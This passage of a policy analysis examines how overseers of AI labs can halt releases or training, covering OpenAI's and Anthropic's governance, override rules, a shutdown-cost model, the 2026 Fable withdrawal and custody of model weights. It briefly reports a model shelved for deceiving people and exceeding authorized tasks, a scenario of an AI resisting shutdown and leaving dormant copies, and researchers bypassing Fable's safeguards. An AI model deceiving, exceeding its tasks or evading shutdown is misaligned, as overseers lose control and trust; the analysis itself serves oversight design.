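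The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the second reading. Preparation has made officials more willing to end a failing bank's independence and impose losses on its investors, but not to let ordinary customers lose money or to try an untested procedure on a very large bank. Credit Suisse's plan could supply capital quickly, but it could not restore customers' trust, and the loss of that trust was the worst part of the crisis. A lab's plan could fail in the same way if it sets aside plenty of cash and the staff leave anyway.

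### Judging whether a collapse threat is true

An overseer who hears that a veto will destroy the lab should first ask what steps would lead to that. In HSBC's case, the feared step was the loss of its American charter, but the US government itself would have decided whether to revoke it. The agencies could have settled that question before choosing a penalty, as they largely did for Credit Suisse two years later. The overseer or a friendly authority may likewise control some of the steps in a lab's collapse. If the danger is that a lender will demand its money back during a halt, the overseer can ask the lender about this now, before a halt is needed.

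It also matters who gives the warning. British officials knew a great deal about HSBC, but they were defending one of their own largest banks. The US Treasury was the obvious source of a second opinion, but it had none to give. Like the British officials, a lab's executives have better information than the overseer and a strong interest in the outcome. An independent estimate of what a halt would do to the lab has to exist before a dispute begins, because a few days is not enough time to produce one.

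Markoff's figures suggest that an overseer should start out skeptical of such warnings, but his core-business test should temper that skepticism. Blocking one release leaves most of a lab's business intact, as in the case of the polluting manufacturer. A long halt to all training is closer to Andersen's case, because the next model is why investors fund the lab and researchers work there. A customer-facing halt on safety grounds might also destroy trust in products already on sale, if the overseer's reasons apply to them too.

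In the threshold model, the overseer's decision depends on how likely it thinks the lab is to collapse. If the fragile lab's displacement stays at 0.5, and the chance of collapse is 0.9 with a real threat and 0.1 with a bluff, the overseer would act at a 36 percent risk of disaster when it knows the threat is real and at 4 percent when it knows the threat is a bluff. If it can't tell and gives each an even chance, its threshold is 20 percent. It would then allow a training run with a 10 percent risk, which it would have stopped if it had known the threat was a bluff. The lab's leaders can therefore keep such a run going by keeping the overseer unsure, without having to prove that the lab would collapse.

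An overseer should also distinguish the company from the services outsiders need. Silicon Valley Bank ceased to exist as an independent company, but its customers could still pay their employees the following Monday. If someone else could keep a lab's services running, the lab's collapse would mainly hurt its owners and staff, and the overseer can give the risk of collapse less weight.

Some warnings of collapse will turn out to be true. Andersen did collapse, and the Supreme Court's ruling came three years too late to help it. The evidence behind a safety veto may also look weaker after a few more months of testing. If the evidence is uncertain and the danger allows it, an overseer has good reason to start with a reversible step, such as blocking one release for a fixed period. The overseer will then also learn how many customers and engineers actually leave, which is better information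 than any earlier warning.

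## Deciding who may stop, remove and overrule

An overseer can start with a small, reversible step only if it has the power to order one. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release but has no stated power over training. Anthropic's trust can change who runs the company, which is one of the most disruptive steps an overseer can take, but it has hardly any power to delay an individual model. The table shows who held the main powers at the two companies in late 2026.

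| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Block a release | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but some risk reports also need the approval of the board and the trust |
| Halt training | Management; the committee can demand safer procedures | Management, under the board's supervision |
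| Remove the chief executive | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | The board, on which the trust elects four of seven directors |
| Remove the overseer | The Foundation's directors choose their own successors | The trustees choose their own successors, but founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Change the rules | The Foundation and the company, after warning the attorneys general of major changes | The company can rewrite its scaling policy; changing the trust's powers takes special votes |

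The lack of power over training matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves can steal its weights, and the lab's staff can use it to help build its successor.

### OpenAI's committee and the board behind it

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, when it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and it holds 26 percent of the shares, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the restructuring, and OpenAI gave them undertakings in return for their consent. Those listed by Delaware's attorney general include the committee's power to halt releases and the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. Under others, the committee's chair may attend meetings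 of the company's board but not sit on it, and at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be off the company's board within a year. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. OpenAI therefore seems to have found its second separate director about a month before the deadline.

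Many of the other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To replace the company's board, many of the Foundation's directors would have to vote themselves off it. The overlap affects the committee less directly, because its chair has no seat on that board to lose. But a board can usually change the membership of its own committees, so a halt that most of the Foundation's directors opposed might not last long.

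The committee may also enter a dispute late. A Safety Advisory Group inside the company assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Sam Altman or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. By the time the committee objects, the sales staff may have promised the model to customers. An overseer who sees the test results when the chief executive does can object before anyone makes such promises.

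### Anthropic's trust and its thin majority

Anthropic's trust could initially elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise in stages to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust now elects four of seven through its single Class T share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that the trust can "generally" remove those directors too.

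The trust's majority is less secure than it appears from these numbers. One of its four seats has additional approval requirements (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). If someone else can refuse the trust's candidate for that seat, the trust can count on only three directors of its own choosing. A vacancy has the same effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company shortly before its share sale, when one of the trust's seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He could therefore have won a vote on a disputed release with the support of two directors, one of them his sister Daniela, the company's president. The conflict of interest would have prevented him from breaking a tie on a motion to dismiss him, but the motion would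 still have failed with only three of six votes.

Even choosing a majority of the directors gives the trust only indirect influence over a model, because the directors supervise the managers, who decide what to train and release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

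The main exception is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But Sharma explains that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's system adds relatively little danger because other companies' systems already create it. A veto makes sense here because a lab can use that argument to excuse almost anything its rivals are also doing. However, managers write the report, so they can avoid the veto by arguing instead that their safeguards are good enough. Somebody outside management should decide which argument a report depends on.

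The trustees' independence also depends on what they hope to do next. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that prevent trustees from having a financial interest in the company. But *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. This does not show that Cuéllar was lenient with the managers beforehand, but a trustee who might want such a job has a reason not to anger them. Banning trustees from joining the company for two years after they leave the trust would remove that reason. The founders also helped choose the first trustees, who have since elected their own successors.

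Very few outsiders can enforce the trust agreement in court. To sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year, and keep them until the lawsuit ends. At the price of the November share sale, that stake would have cost roughly $100 billion, and nobody who first bought shares then can qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also sue, but a lawsuit would probably concern their own conduct. The trust also loosens one ordinary safeguard. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board, and lets it opt out of some rules on independent directors.

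### From an investors' override to an insiders' override

An override is a rule that lets investors, founders or staff cancel the overseer's powers or remove its appointees. Anthropic's trust has had one from early on. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In a 2023 account quoted by AI Lab Watch, the lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". According to earlier reports, the supermajority was 85 percent. Under such a rule, investors with a little more than 15 percent between them could stop all the others from overriding the trustees.

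Outsiders had difficulty examining the override. loops found nothing like it in the company's charter, which required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one. The override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private until it filed the agreement with its prospectus in October 2026.

The share sale added two groups of voters. The seven founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no economic value and vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Judging this override requires knowing what majority of employee votes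 it takes, whether there is a waiting period, and whether the trustees lose one decision or all their powers. The charter and trust agreement should specify these terms.

Under the 85 percent rule, investors could feel safer about giving money to a company whose trustees they had not chosen. But if the votes of founders and staff are decisive, the override mainly protects the people whose work the trust oversees. Public investors get much less from it, because they share 49.9 percent of the general vote however many shares they own, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If Anthropic applied the 85 percent rule to these general votes, the founders would need about 70 percent of the votes that everyone else holds, which would be much harder than persuading their own employees.

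Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. But Microsoft had no vote over OpenAI's board in 2023 either, and its job offers still helped reverse Altman's dismissal. A supplier can also pressure the lab through its contracts.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. A serious safety dispute might divide the founders, and investors would then decide the general vote. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but describes it as a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

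The Class E shares also affect the threat to leave. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. OpenAI's staff, who had no vote, threatened to walk out in 2023. Anthropic's staff could stay and vote, and those who left for a rival would reduce their own side's votes. A mass exit may therefore be less likely, but partly because voting gives staff an easier way to end the veto.

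### How an override changes the overseer's decision

Overseers can be wrong, careless or self-interested, so there is a case for letting someone override them. Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who answer to nobody is a good reason to allow an override, and investors might refuse to fund a lab without one. But an overseer who expects to be overruled may never act.

The threshold model can show when this happens. Let r be the chance that somebody overrules the veto, quickly enough to cancel both its benefit and the risk of collapse. Let K be what the overseer loses by being overruled, such as its seat and its influence over later decisions. The overseer will act when (1 − r)p(1 − d)H is greater than (1 − r)qL + rK, so the threshold becomes:

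p* = (qL + rK/(1 − r)) / ((1 − d)H)

If K is zero, the override does not change the threshold. The overseer will lose some disputes, but it has no reason to avoid them. Suppose K is 10, half as bad as losing the lab. At the sturdier lab, where the threshold was 5 percent, a one-in-five chance of being overruled raises it to about 8 percent. An even chance raises it to 17.5 percent, and a four-in-five chance to 55 percent. If the chance of being overruled is above about 88 percent, the overseer would not act even if it were certain of disaster.

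A rule for reversing one decision therefore does less harm than a rule for dismissing the people who made it. Investors can still have the power to remove a bad trustee, but they should use a separate vote, held at a fixed time of year or after a long wait. K is much smaller if trustees know they cannot be removed that month for blocking a release.

### Majorities, waiting periods and outside consent

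A high voting threshold offers less protection than it seems. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, 91 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed the letter demanding its reversal, enough to meet even an 85 percent threshold. When people sign partly because they expect others to, as they probably did then, support can rise from half to nearly all without anyone learning anything new about the danger.

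A waiting period deals with this better. If an override could take effect only 30 days after the vote, and staff had to confirm it at the end, people would have time to read the overseer's reasons and see whether the lab was really falling apart. Customers and suppliers would also know the halt would last at least a month and could plan around it. But a mistaken veto would last at least a month too. The wait should be about as long as the tests that could settle the dispute, and it can be shorter for a release block than for a change of leaders.

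The strongest protection is to require the consent of someone who neither owns shares in the lab nor works there. OpenAI's undertakings give Delaware's attorney general notice of governance changes. Anthropic must warn its trust before certain actions, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice helps with the problem Ben & Jerry's directors had when Unilever sold the business they were trying to restrict. But it only gives an overseer time to object, and the overseer cannot block the action unless the rules also require their consent.

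The outside reviewer should answer a narrow question, which could be just whether the overseer had evidence that met the veto's written conditions. A panel of technical experts could probably answer it within two weeks. A federal court reviewing a bank takeover is similarly limited and does not judge whether the takeover was wise. If the lab's reviewer also had to judge whether the lab would survive, executives could pressure the reviewer instead of the overseer by warning that the lab would collapse.

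Those conditions need to be specific. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A reviewer can check whether a model exceeded a stated score for helping with a cyberattack, but would struggle to apply a rule against harming humanity.

An outside party can also be slow, timid or open to political pressure. An American bank takeover needs the agreement of three authorities, so any one of them can prevent it. A lab should require similar agreement to override the veto, but let the overseer begin a short halt alone. The rules must also cover what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. A halt of a few weeks should stand, because little is lost by waiting, but a halt of many months should lapse unless the reviewer supports it.

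### Starting with small powers

The same reasoning supports giving an overseer several powers of increasing strength rather than a single drastic one. An overseer that can only dismiss the board must risk the lab's collapse to act on any dispute, even a minor one. It will probably let minor disputes pass, and the lab's leaders will learn that they can ignore it.

Suppose the overseer of the fragile lab can order a two-week delay for more tests. The delay has a 1 percent chance of destroying the lab, a false alarm does 0.5 units of harm, and nothing moves elsewhere. The tests would reveal a real danger only three times in ten, so the delay prevents an expected harm of 30p instead of 100p. With L still at 20, the overseer should order the delay whenever p is above 0.7/30.5, or about 2 percent. Counting false alarms, the overseer would not use the full veto until p reached 47 percent. But if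 the tests find the danger, p may rise well above 47 percent, and the full veto becomes the better choice. Being able to order a less harmful delay first can therefore make the full veto more credible.

The following set of powers would fit this reasoning. The time limits are only illustrative.

| Step | Who can order it | How long it lasts | Check on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release or the start of a training run | Any two members of the overseer | 14 days, renewable once | Written reasons; no override |
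| Block one release | A majority of the overseer | Until the model passes a named test | The board can overrule after 30 days, with the outside reviewer's consent |
| Halt a training run | A majority, with a written technical finding | 90 days, renewable with the reviewer's consent | The same as for a release block |
| Remove the chief executive | Two-thirds of the overseer | Permanently | The reviewer must agree beforehand |

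Nobody can override the short delay, because organizing an override would take longer than the delay itself. Dismissing the chief executive is checked before it happens, because reversing a dismissal can leave the company worse off than either keeping the chief executive or sticking with the dismissal. Closing the whole company should also involve a public authority, because it would affect so many outsiders.

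Several of Sharma's proposals would strengthen any of these powers. The rules should state what evidence triggers a pause and what must change before work restarts. The lab should record who overrode a pause, and why, before the release goes ahead, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". Managers who ignore a pause should face consequences fixed in advance. Because a lab that cannot afford a pause will not take one, Sharma also wants finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before each launch.

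An overseer with graduated powers may be afraid to use the harsher ones and keep ordering tests instead, as bank supervisors do when they hope a weak bank will recover. Allowing only one renewal of a testing order limits this, because the overseer must then either block the model or publicly allow its release. Two hostile members could also use repeated delays to harass the lab. The rules could allow them one delay per model, or require a majority vote for any delay after the first.

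### What managers stopped in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 show how much damage the milder steps do. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

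OpenAI survived this release block and had a replacement on sale within weeks. The company lost some income and perhaps some ground to rivals, but it did not come close to collapse. This is a clear counterexample to any executive's claim that blocking one model would destroy a leading lab. It is only one case, though, and a lab with no successor nearly ready would have suffered more.

Anthropic went further on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research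 on making AI more capable. These measures resemble the milder steps in the table. The release pause is the best designed because it ends when the filters have improved, rather than on a date that may arrive too soon.

The six-week training delay may have achieved little by itself. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay's length. The small effect is not surprising, because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continued during the delay. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off. It also measures only time, whereas Amodei's stated aim was to use the six weeks to make the next model safer. If the staff fix a serious security weakness in that period, the delay could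 be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

In all these cases, managers chose when to stop and how to explain it, and the staff had no reason to see the pause as an attack on their leaders. Managers also tend to choose pauses they believe the company can withstand. These cases show that a lab can survive a short stop, but not that an outside overseer could force one on a chief executive who objected. Anthropic's trustees had no direct power to order the November delay, and Amodei could presumably have ended it without asking them.

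A promise by managers to stop is also easy to withdraw. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. *The Filing*, published by thesythesis.ai, reports that the third version dropped the binding pause. Anthropic knew about its rivals when it made the promise, though the usual argument for such a change may be right: a careful lab that stops alone only lets less careful ones overtake it. The commitment became inconvenient as competition grew, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. In the threshold model, the loss from undoing the commitment (A) was too small to prevent the change.

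*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists five possible checks on Anthropic's next training run: customers, computing partners, public shareholders, the trust and the scaling policy, which it calls "the mast it untied". It argues that every check except the trust either no longer works or never did. The November delay shows that managers can still choose to wait when none of these checks forces them to. But if they change their minds, only the trust has the job of objecting, and it can do so only through the board. Anthropic could make its next promise harder to withdraw by requiring the trust's consent to any change that weakens the conditions for a pause.

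## Keeping essential services running when a model or lab is shut down

A hospital may use a lab's model to sort urgent messages from patients, and a power company may use it to find flaws in its software. If a veto would cut off their access overnight, the overseer has a good reason not to use it, even if the lab would survive.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes this argument about much larger emergencies, in which officials might have to shut down data centers, networks or power plants to stop an AI system that nobody controls. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and so recommends strengthening food, medicine and power supplies beforehand. No experiment supports this claim, but it fits the HSBC case, in which nobody could tell prosecutors how much harm a conviction would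 do.

To illustrate the possible effect in the threshold model, let S be the harm to outsiders from losing the service, which happens whether or not the danger is real. Leaving false alarms aside, the overseer acts when p(1 − d)H exceeds qL + S. The sturdier lab's threshold was 5 percent, and an S of 20 raises it to 24/80, or 30 percent. If customers have a fallback that cuts S to 4, the threshold drops to 8/80, or 10 percent.

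### The withdrawal of Fable

The best real test so far is the government-ordered withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on June 9, and Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

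The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It banned use by foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

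Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this use of export controls. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a license for exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

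Both grounds were open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Fable users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the order a week later. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Acting alone, Commerce could therefore move much faster than the three authorities that must agree to an American bank takeover, but it published no test that the models had to pass before returning.

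Most customers lost little. Fable had been on sale for only three days, according to Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, and Anthropic's older models kept running. GitHub (2026) removed Fable from its coding assistant the same day but kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. At a competing service, users who chose Fable got error messages until engineers removed it from the menu, and they had to pick another model by hand, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Anthropic's subscribers lost the last ten days of access to Fable at no extra charge, which was due to run until June 22, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

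Legion told the court that it had lost the tool at the center of its development, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was seeking an injunction, so it had an incentive to describe its losses in strong terms. The organizations that used Mythos for defense probably had a more serious problem. Anthropic considered Mythos better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so its users had no equal substitute. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss hampered American allies' cyber capabilities.

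Access came back in stages. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on June 26. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but reserved the right to change its mind. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique over 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocked a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 would now answer instead. Harmless coding requests would be blocked more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

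The order may have prevented very little harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a stake in this finding, but if it was right, an attacker could have used one of those models instead. The damage to the company was also limited. The forecasting firm FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its share sale by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent, and the sale went ahead in November 2026.

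This was close to the easiest shutdown a lab could face. A model that had been on sale for a year would be part of many more products, and if every model had stopped, there would have been no Opus 4.8 to fall back on. Anthropic cut off everybody because it could not tell whom the order covered, so a lab should verify in advance which organizations provide critical services and be able to serve only them. A stop order should also exempt the people who fix the fault. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the models for two weeks, although some of them may have been needed to repair the safeguards.

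### What has to keep running

Banks identify their critical functions by asking whose sudden end would hurt the financial system. The equivalent list for a lab is fairly short.

| Critical function | Why outsiders need it | When it may end |
|---|---|---|
| Service to hospitals, government and infrastructure | People may be hurt if it stops without warning | When each customer has a working substitute, or at once if the model is too dangerous to run |
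| Security of model weights | A thief could run the model without any safeguards | When no copy is left |
| Misuse monitoring | Attackers may use the models that are still running | When no model is running and staff have reviewed the stored requests |
| Incident response | Somebody has to investigate new faults and warn those at risk | When the weights are locked away and no case is open |
| Custody of user data | It includes medical, legal and commercial secrets | When the lab has returned or deleted the data |

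Training, new releases, sales to new customers and most consumer features can stop on the first day. A lab's managers may object because these activities bring in most of its growth, but stopping them would seriously harm few people outside the lab.

A hospital's uses of a model also vary in how critical they are. It can wait a week for help with drafting letters, but perhaps only an hour for a tool that sorts emergency patients. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes ranking each use of AI by how critical it is and how easily something else could replace it. British financial firms already have to state how much disruption each of their important services can tolerate. A lab could ask its critical customers for the same figure, because a plan to restore service within two days won't help a hospital that can manage only an hour without its emergency tool.

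Shelby also warns that many firms may depend on the same few labs and that none of them can see this. A lab can see more of it because it knows its direct customers. But some hospitals will use its model through another company's software, so the lab has to ask its resellers which critical services they supply. If several large customers name the same rival as their fallback, somebody should check that the rival has enough machines to serve them all at the same time.

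A weaker substitute model that takes over overnight could fail without anyone noticing. Shelby calls this silent degradation, in which a system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse, so the usual checks show nothing wrong. Customers therefore need to try the substitute on their own work beforehand and decide what error rate is too high. Gartner advises them to choose a substitute according to the risk of each task instead of accepting the supplier's default, and to expect that people will have to take back some of the work.

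Misuse monitoring can conflict with the custody of user data. Anthropic keeps the requests that customers send to Fable for 30 days. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* explains that some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. A lab that deleted all its user data on the first day of a shutdown would protect its customers' privacy but destroy the evidence of who had misused the model. It could instead lock the data, let only investigators read it, and delete it after a fixed period.

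Ordinary chatbot users are not critical customers in this sense, but a sudden withdrawal can still distress them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that people can form powerful bonds with particular models, and argues that labs should warn users before shutting off access, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception seems right, and an overseer who blocks a model for a lesser reason can usually give a few weeks' notice.

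### Procedures for four kinds of shutdown

A resolution plan needs a separate procedure for each kind of shutdown, because a fallback that works in one may not exist in another.

| Case | First day | First week | First quarter | Fallback for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model withdrawn | Switch it off everywhere, including at resellers; publish the test for its return | Reproduce the fault; help critical customers check their substitute | Repair the model, have outsiders test it and restore it in stages, or retire it | An older model from the same lab |
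| Training halted, older models still serving | Save the unfinished model and lock it away; check that customer service doesn't depend on it | Move staff and machines to testing and security; promise customers a minimum period of service | Resume, change or abandon the run; extend support for older models | None needed at first, but a second supplier if the halt lasts |
| All service stopped | Cut off all use, including inside the lab; call critical customers; preserve the records | Help customers retrieve their data and settle in with a substitute | Restart the safest model first, for critical customers, or begin closing | Another company's model, or people |
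| Company closed | Stop sales and research; lock away the weights; keep the security staff and name someone to run the closure | List every copy of the weights; give customers a closing date | Move critical customers; return or delete user data; settle who keeps the weights | An approved operator runs an older model until they have moved |

When a lab withdraws one model, the hardest decision is when to bring it back. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a threat from removing it, and points out that lifting the containment too early recreates the original danger. This is another reason to tie the end of a withdrawal to a named test instead of a fixed date, and customers need to know what the test is. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* could tell them only that the company did not know "if or when" Fable would return.

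The procedure should also prevent a minor fault from causing a full withdrawal. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the method. A plan could require the lab to withdraw the model if the score is above a cutoff, and otherwise to fix the fault while the model stays in service. Anthropic is drafting the scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have money at stake in the result, so the overseer should set the cutoff.

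Halting a training run is much easier on customers, who may not notice for months. The lab can save the unfinished model and resume training later. But the saved file may be what worried the overseer, so the lab has to guard it as carefully as a finished model. A halt also becomes harder to sustain over time. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose writer was about to join OpenAI, argues that a lab recovers much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Revenue from old models can fund a long halt only if customers don't leave for newer ones.

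A lab would stop all service if a fault affected every model, or if an AI system were acting outside the lab's control. Gruetzemacher recommends a different response to each. For accidents, a lab can install automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a stock market, which stop everything quickly and are easy to reset. A system that resists being stopped may require a series of stronger measures, and it might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. Cutting off customers would achieve little against such a system if the lab's own staff and software kept using the model.

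In a full stop, the lab can't supply a hospital with any model, so the hospital must already have a contract with another supplier and have practiced switching to it. Some customers can automate the switch. Vercel, which resells access to many companies' models, lets customers name a fallback model in advance. Automatic switching suits routine work such as summarizing documents. For tasks where an error could injure a patient, stopping the AI system and letting staff take over is safer.

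Closing the company takes the longest and is the most likely to go wrong, because the people who know how to run and guard the models are about to lose their jobs. The approved operator should be able to run one older model without them. The lab can test this by having the operator serve a few customers for a week while the lab is still healthy.

### Who keeps the weights

A lab's model weights are as dangerous after it closes as they were before, whereas a failed bank's loans do no further harm to the public once a sound company owns them. The people who guard the weights may also be leaving for other jobs, and several companies may have copies. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own platforms, so the weights are probably on machines that it doesn't own. A lab should keep an up-to-date list of these copies, since nobody will be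 able to reconstruct one reliably after most of the engineers have left.

Bankruptcy makes this problem worse. Whoever manages a bankrupt lab has to raise money for its creditors, and the weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. The highest bidder might be a company that cares less about safety than the lab did. American bankruptcy law lets a court appoint an ombudsman to protect customers' personal data in a sale, but it has no similar role for judging whether a buyer can be trusted with a dangerous model. Export and foreign-investment rules might keep the weights from a foreign buyer, but they wouldn't stop a careless American company from buying them.

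A lab can restrict the sale of its weights in advance, by contract or by giving a custodian rights over them. It has to do this while it is financially healthy, because courts can reverse a transfer that an insolvent company made for less than fair value in the two years before its bankruptcy. Creditors would ask the court to do so. There are four main options for what happens to the weights.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
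|---|---|---|
| Escrow: an independent holder releases the weights on stated conditions | An approved operator can keep serving critical customers | Somebody has to judge whether the conditions are met |
| Transfer to a public body | The government can protect the weights and continue essential services | Officials may put the model to uses the lab refused |
| Sealed storage: the weights stay encrypted and offline, and several people hold parts of the key | Investigators can still examine the model | A thief or a future government may get hold of it |
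| Deletion | Nobody can misuse the deleted copies | It is irreversible, and a forgotten or stolen copy may survive |

Escrow suits an older model that hospitals still use and that the overseer considers safe. The dangerous model that led to the veto should go into sealed storage, with the key split so that at least one part is held outside the government and another outside the company. Once the investigation and any lawsuits are over, the case for deleting the model is strong, because keeping it then mainly creates a risk of theft.

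Recent events give reasons for caution about choosing a public body as custodian, though it looks like the natural choice. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove. If the department later acquired the weights, it could use the models for those purposes despite the refusal. A custodian also needs skilled staff available every day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI models, has people who can do this work, and it was testing Fable's safeguards by the end of June. But its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring, according to Hyperdimensional.

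Before deleting anything, the lab should preserve its test results, training records, incident reports, and the overseer's reasons for acting. It should also keep the requests that show misuse and a digital fingerprint of each set of weights. Investigators can use the fingerprint to recognize an exact copy that turns up elsewhere, but not an altered copy. Written records cannot replace the model while its behavior is in dispute, because investigators may want to ask it questions that nobody thought of before the shutdown.

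### The proposal that a leading lab should close

The online essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that one of the leading labs, no matter which, should close and announce that it does not know how to make powerful AI safe. In response to the usual objection that someone else would build the same thing, it says governments could hardly ignore a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars for this reason. Other labs that say they would like to slow down might also conclude that coordination is possible. The essay says the closure probably wouldn't bring about good regulation or a general slowdown by itself, but argues that racing ahead with some safety research is even less likely to work.

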